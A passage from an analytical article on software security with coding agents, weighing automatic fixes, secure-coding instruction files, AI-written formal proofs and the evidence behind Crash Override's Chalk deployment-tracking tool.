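Automatic fixing is also improving. Anderson reports that GitHub's tool speeds up fixes threefold overall and twelvefold for SQL injection. If this continues, Curphey's ranking of findings will matter less, but his deployment records will keep more of their value because a fix doesn't protect users until it reaches production. He told the podcast that a team may believe it has fixed a flaw when the fix hasn't been deployed yet.

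### Preventing flaws in the first place

Another answer is to have agents write secure code from the start. Instruction files like those OpenSSF recommends are easy to add. Anderson goes further and proposes that agents consult a company's security rules through a live connection while they write. Anderson would keep the traditional scanners to catch flaws the agents miss and to provide an audit trail. If agents avoid writing most flaws, there will be far fewer findings to rank.

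This would deal with the growth in findings at its source, which Chalk cannot do. Curphey's best reply would be that a company has to know which agents it has before it can instruct them, and has to protect the instructions from the kind of tampering Anderson describes. But he doesn't need to oppose the idea, because his 2026 work on secure coding documentation has a similar aim.

Machine-checked proofs offer a much stronger guarantee than scanners, which can miss flaws, because a proof establishes that a stated kind of failure cannot happen under stated conditions. Such proofs used to be impractical for most software; proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries,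 in work with a partner called Theorem. For one library, the proofs rule out memory errors in single-threaded test programs for any input up to a set size.

For widely shared components, this could eventually make some kinds of scanning unnecessary. But a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. A program can be free of memory errors and still show one customer another customer's invoices, and few companies have written down their rules about invoices precisely enough to prove that a program follows them. A proof also applies only to particular code, so a company relying on one has to know that the version running in production is the version that was proved. Chalk can provide that kind of information.

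### When nobody runs the tools

Anderson argues that the existing tools haven't really failed. The security company Escape.tech found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities and 400 exposed secrets, such as passwords, in 5,600 publicly available vibe-coded applications. Many people took findings like these as evidence that AppSec no longer works. Anderson replies that the applications never went through any security process, so nobody had run the tools on them.

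Anderson offers no evidence that this was true of all 5,600, but it is plausible for most of them, and ordinary scanners are good at finding exposed passwords. On this view, a company should first make sure that all its code passes through the checks it already has. This weakens the case for buying a more sophisticated scanner but helps Curphey, because a company cannot check applications that it doesn't know exist. PwC's *A CISO and AppSec perspective* (2026) similarly concludes that AppSec should govern what software enters, changes and remains in production.

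It is less good for Chalk. The vibe-coded applications that worry Anderson are often the least likely to pass through an official build pipeline. A company could deal with many of them, possibly without chalk marks, by giving staff an approved place to build and publish, with scanning on by default.

### Who uses it, and does it work?

Crash Override says that several Fortune 50 companies use Chalk, but does not name them. Its best public reference is Gabriel Lawrence, a security executive at Toyota Motor North America. In Crash Override's funding announcement, he said he could now see how applications move from build systems into the cloud. He also said he had worked with the team for years, so he is not a neutral source. On its home page, the company quotes an Amazon security engineer who calls the product a "practical path" to clearer code ownership, but it does not say whether Amazon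 uses the product.

Open-source adoption looks modest. *Crash Override* (2026), an AI-compiled profile on the security specialist Lenny Zeltser's website that no human checked, reports that Chalk had 16 contributors and 415 GitHub stars, a rough measure of developers' interest, in March 2026. By July, Cankurt counted roughly 474 stars for Chalk and Ocular combined. For comparison, Curphey said in 2023 that developers had downloaded ZAP's Docker image ten million times in a month. A tool for large companies can succeed without many stars, but the founders' philosophy suggests that developers should be adopting Chalk on their own, and there is little sign of that in these numbers.

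Crash Override competed in the RSAC Innovation Sandbox in March 2026 and lost to Geordie AI, whose product discovers the AI agents running in a company and monitors what they do. Geordie AI has a similar diagnosis, that organisations don't know what they are running, but it tracks agents instead of the software they build. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* compared Crash Override's product to an AirTag for software and predicted that most of the finalists would become part of larger security platforms.

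The company also claims that Chalk can cut a 40-minute diagnosis to seconds. It has published no measurements to support this, and there appears to be no independent study of whether Chalk's users resolve incidents faster or ship fewer vulnerabilities. A customer could test the speed claim fairly easily by timing how long it takes to identify the owner and version of a failing service before and after installing Chalk. It would be harder to test whether Chalk reduces vulnerabilities, because a company that starts keeping better records may well find more flaws at first.
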